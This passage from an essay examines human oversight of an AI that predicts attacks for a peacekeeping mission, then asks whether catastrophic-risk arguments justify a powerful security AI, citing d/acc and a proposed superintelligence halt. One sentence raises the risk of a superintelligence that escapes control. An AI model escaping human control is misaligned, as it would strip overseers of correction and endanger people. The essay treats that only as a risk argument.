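Suppose the AI predicts 50 attacks and the mission accepts. The contract names the deputy commander as the person who decides where patrols go. She writes her own list of 12 villages before opening the AI's, so that she doesn't simply copy it, and she records her reasons whether or not she follows its advice. If the lists have no villages in common, she has 24 to consider. At half an hour each, that takes 12 hours, so she needs an assistant to finish in a day.

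About ten villages a week will get a patrol they turn out not to need. Some will object, because soldiers frighten away traders or make the armed groups suspect villagers of informing. They can appeal to an official outside the commander's staff, who has a week to reply and can order the mission to correct its data or guard the village from further away. If one village in ten appeals, the official will have about one case a week. Nobody may detain a villager because the AI flagged the village.

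The contract expires after 12 months. Unless the head of the mission signs a new one, the software then stops working and the company deletes the mission's data. Armed groups will probably have adapted by then, so the original trial is not enough to justify renewal. Because the deputy commander writes her own list first, auditors can keep comparing it with the AI's throughout the year. This comparison is less reliable than the sealed trial because patrols deter some attacks, but the mission can act on good warnings while it is being made.

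Finally, the mission practises working without the AI for one week every three months, so that its officers can still plan patrols themselves. The AI was finding about 0.9 more attacks a week than the officers, so the drills will cause patrols to miss about four attacks a year. Commanders will be tempted to cancel the drills because of this.

### If one attacker could kill everyone

The mission's good system still fails to predict 54 of 104 attacks. That may be acceptable if the alternative misses more, but not if a single attacker could kill most of humanity in an afternoon. Public warnings would then come too late, and a defence that stopped 99 of 100 attackers could still let the remaining one cause that many deaths.

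Buterin found a version of this objection the most compelling criticism of d/acc: superintelligence might arrive within about six years, before people have built the defences he wants. He supports legal liability for harm caused by AI and, if that proves too weak, the ability to shut down 90 to 99% of the world's AI computing power for a year or two. He admits that both are stopgaps, because a laptop may eventually do what once needed a supercomputer.

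*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further. It calls even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and argues that a halt has to cover every country. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. Governments, not an AI, would enforce these rules. Someone who believes that weak measures will fail can therefore still prefer to give strong powers to inspectors rather than to an AI, especially if the catastrophe they fear is a superintelligence that escapes control.

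For the objection to justify a powerful security AI, five things would have to be true:

1. One person or a small group can cause an irreversible catastrophe, or soon will be able to.
2. Treaties, control of materials and better defences cannot reduce the danger enough.
3. The AI would stop nearly all such attempts, including those by people with no links to known suspects.
4. Its builders could install it in time without provoking a war.
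5. It would remove more risk than it added.

The fifth condition depends on how well the limited measures work. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% a year with no new protection, 2% with limited measures and 0.5% with a powerful AI, not counting the danger from the AI itself. The AI is then the better choice only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe, through error or misuse, is below about 1.5% a year. If the limited measures reduce the risk only to 4%, the AI is the better choice as long as its own risk is below about 3.5%.

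Nobody could establish such figures by experience. Showing with 95% confidence that the AI's own risk was below 1.5% a year would take about 200 years without a catastrophe. Supporters can fairly reply that nobody has measured the 5% either, and that waiting could be as irreversible as installing the AI. But limited measures such as air filters and controls on DNA synthesis would reduce the danger from engineered diseases whichever estimate is right, and governments can start on them before deciding who should control a powerful AI.
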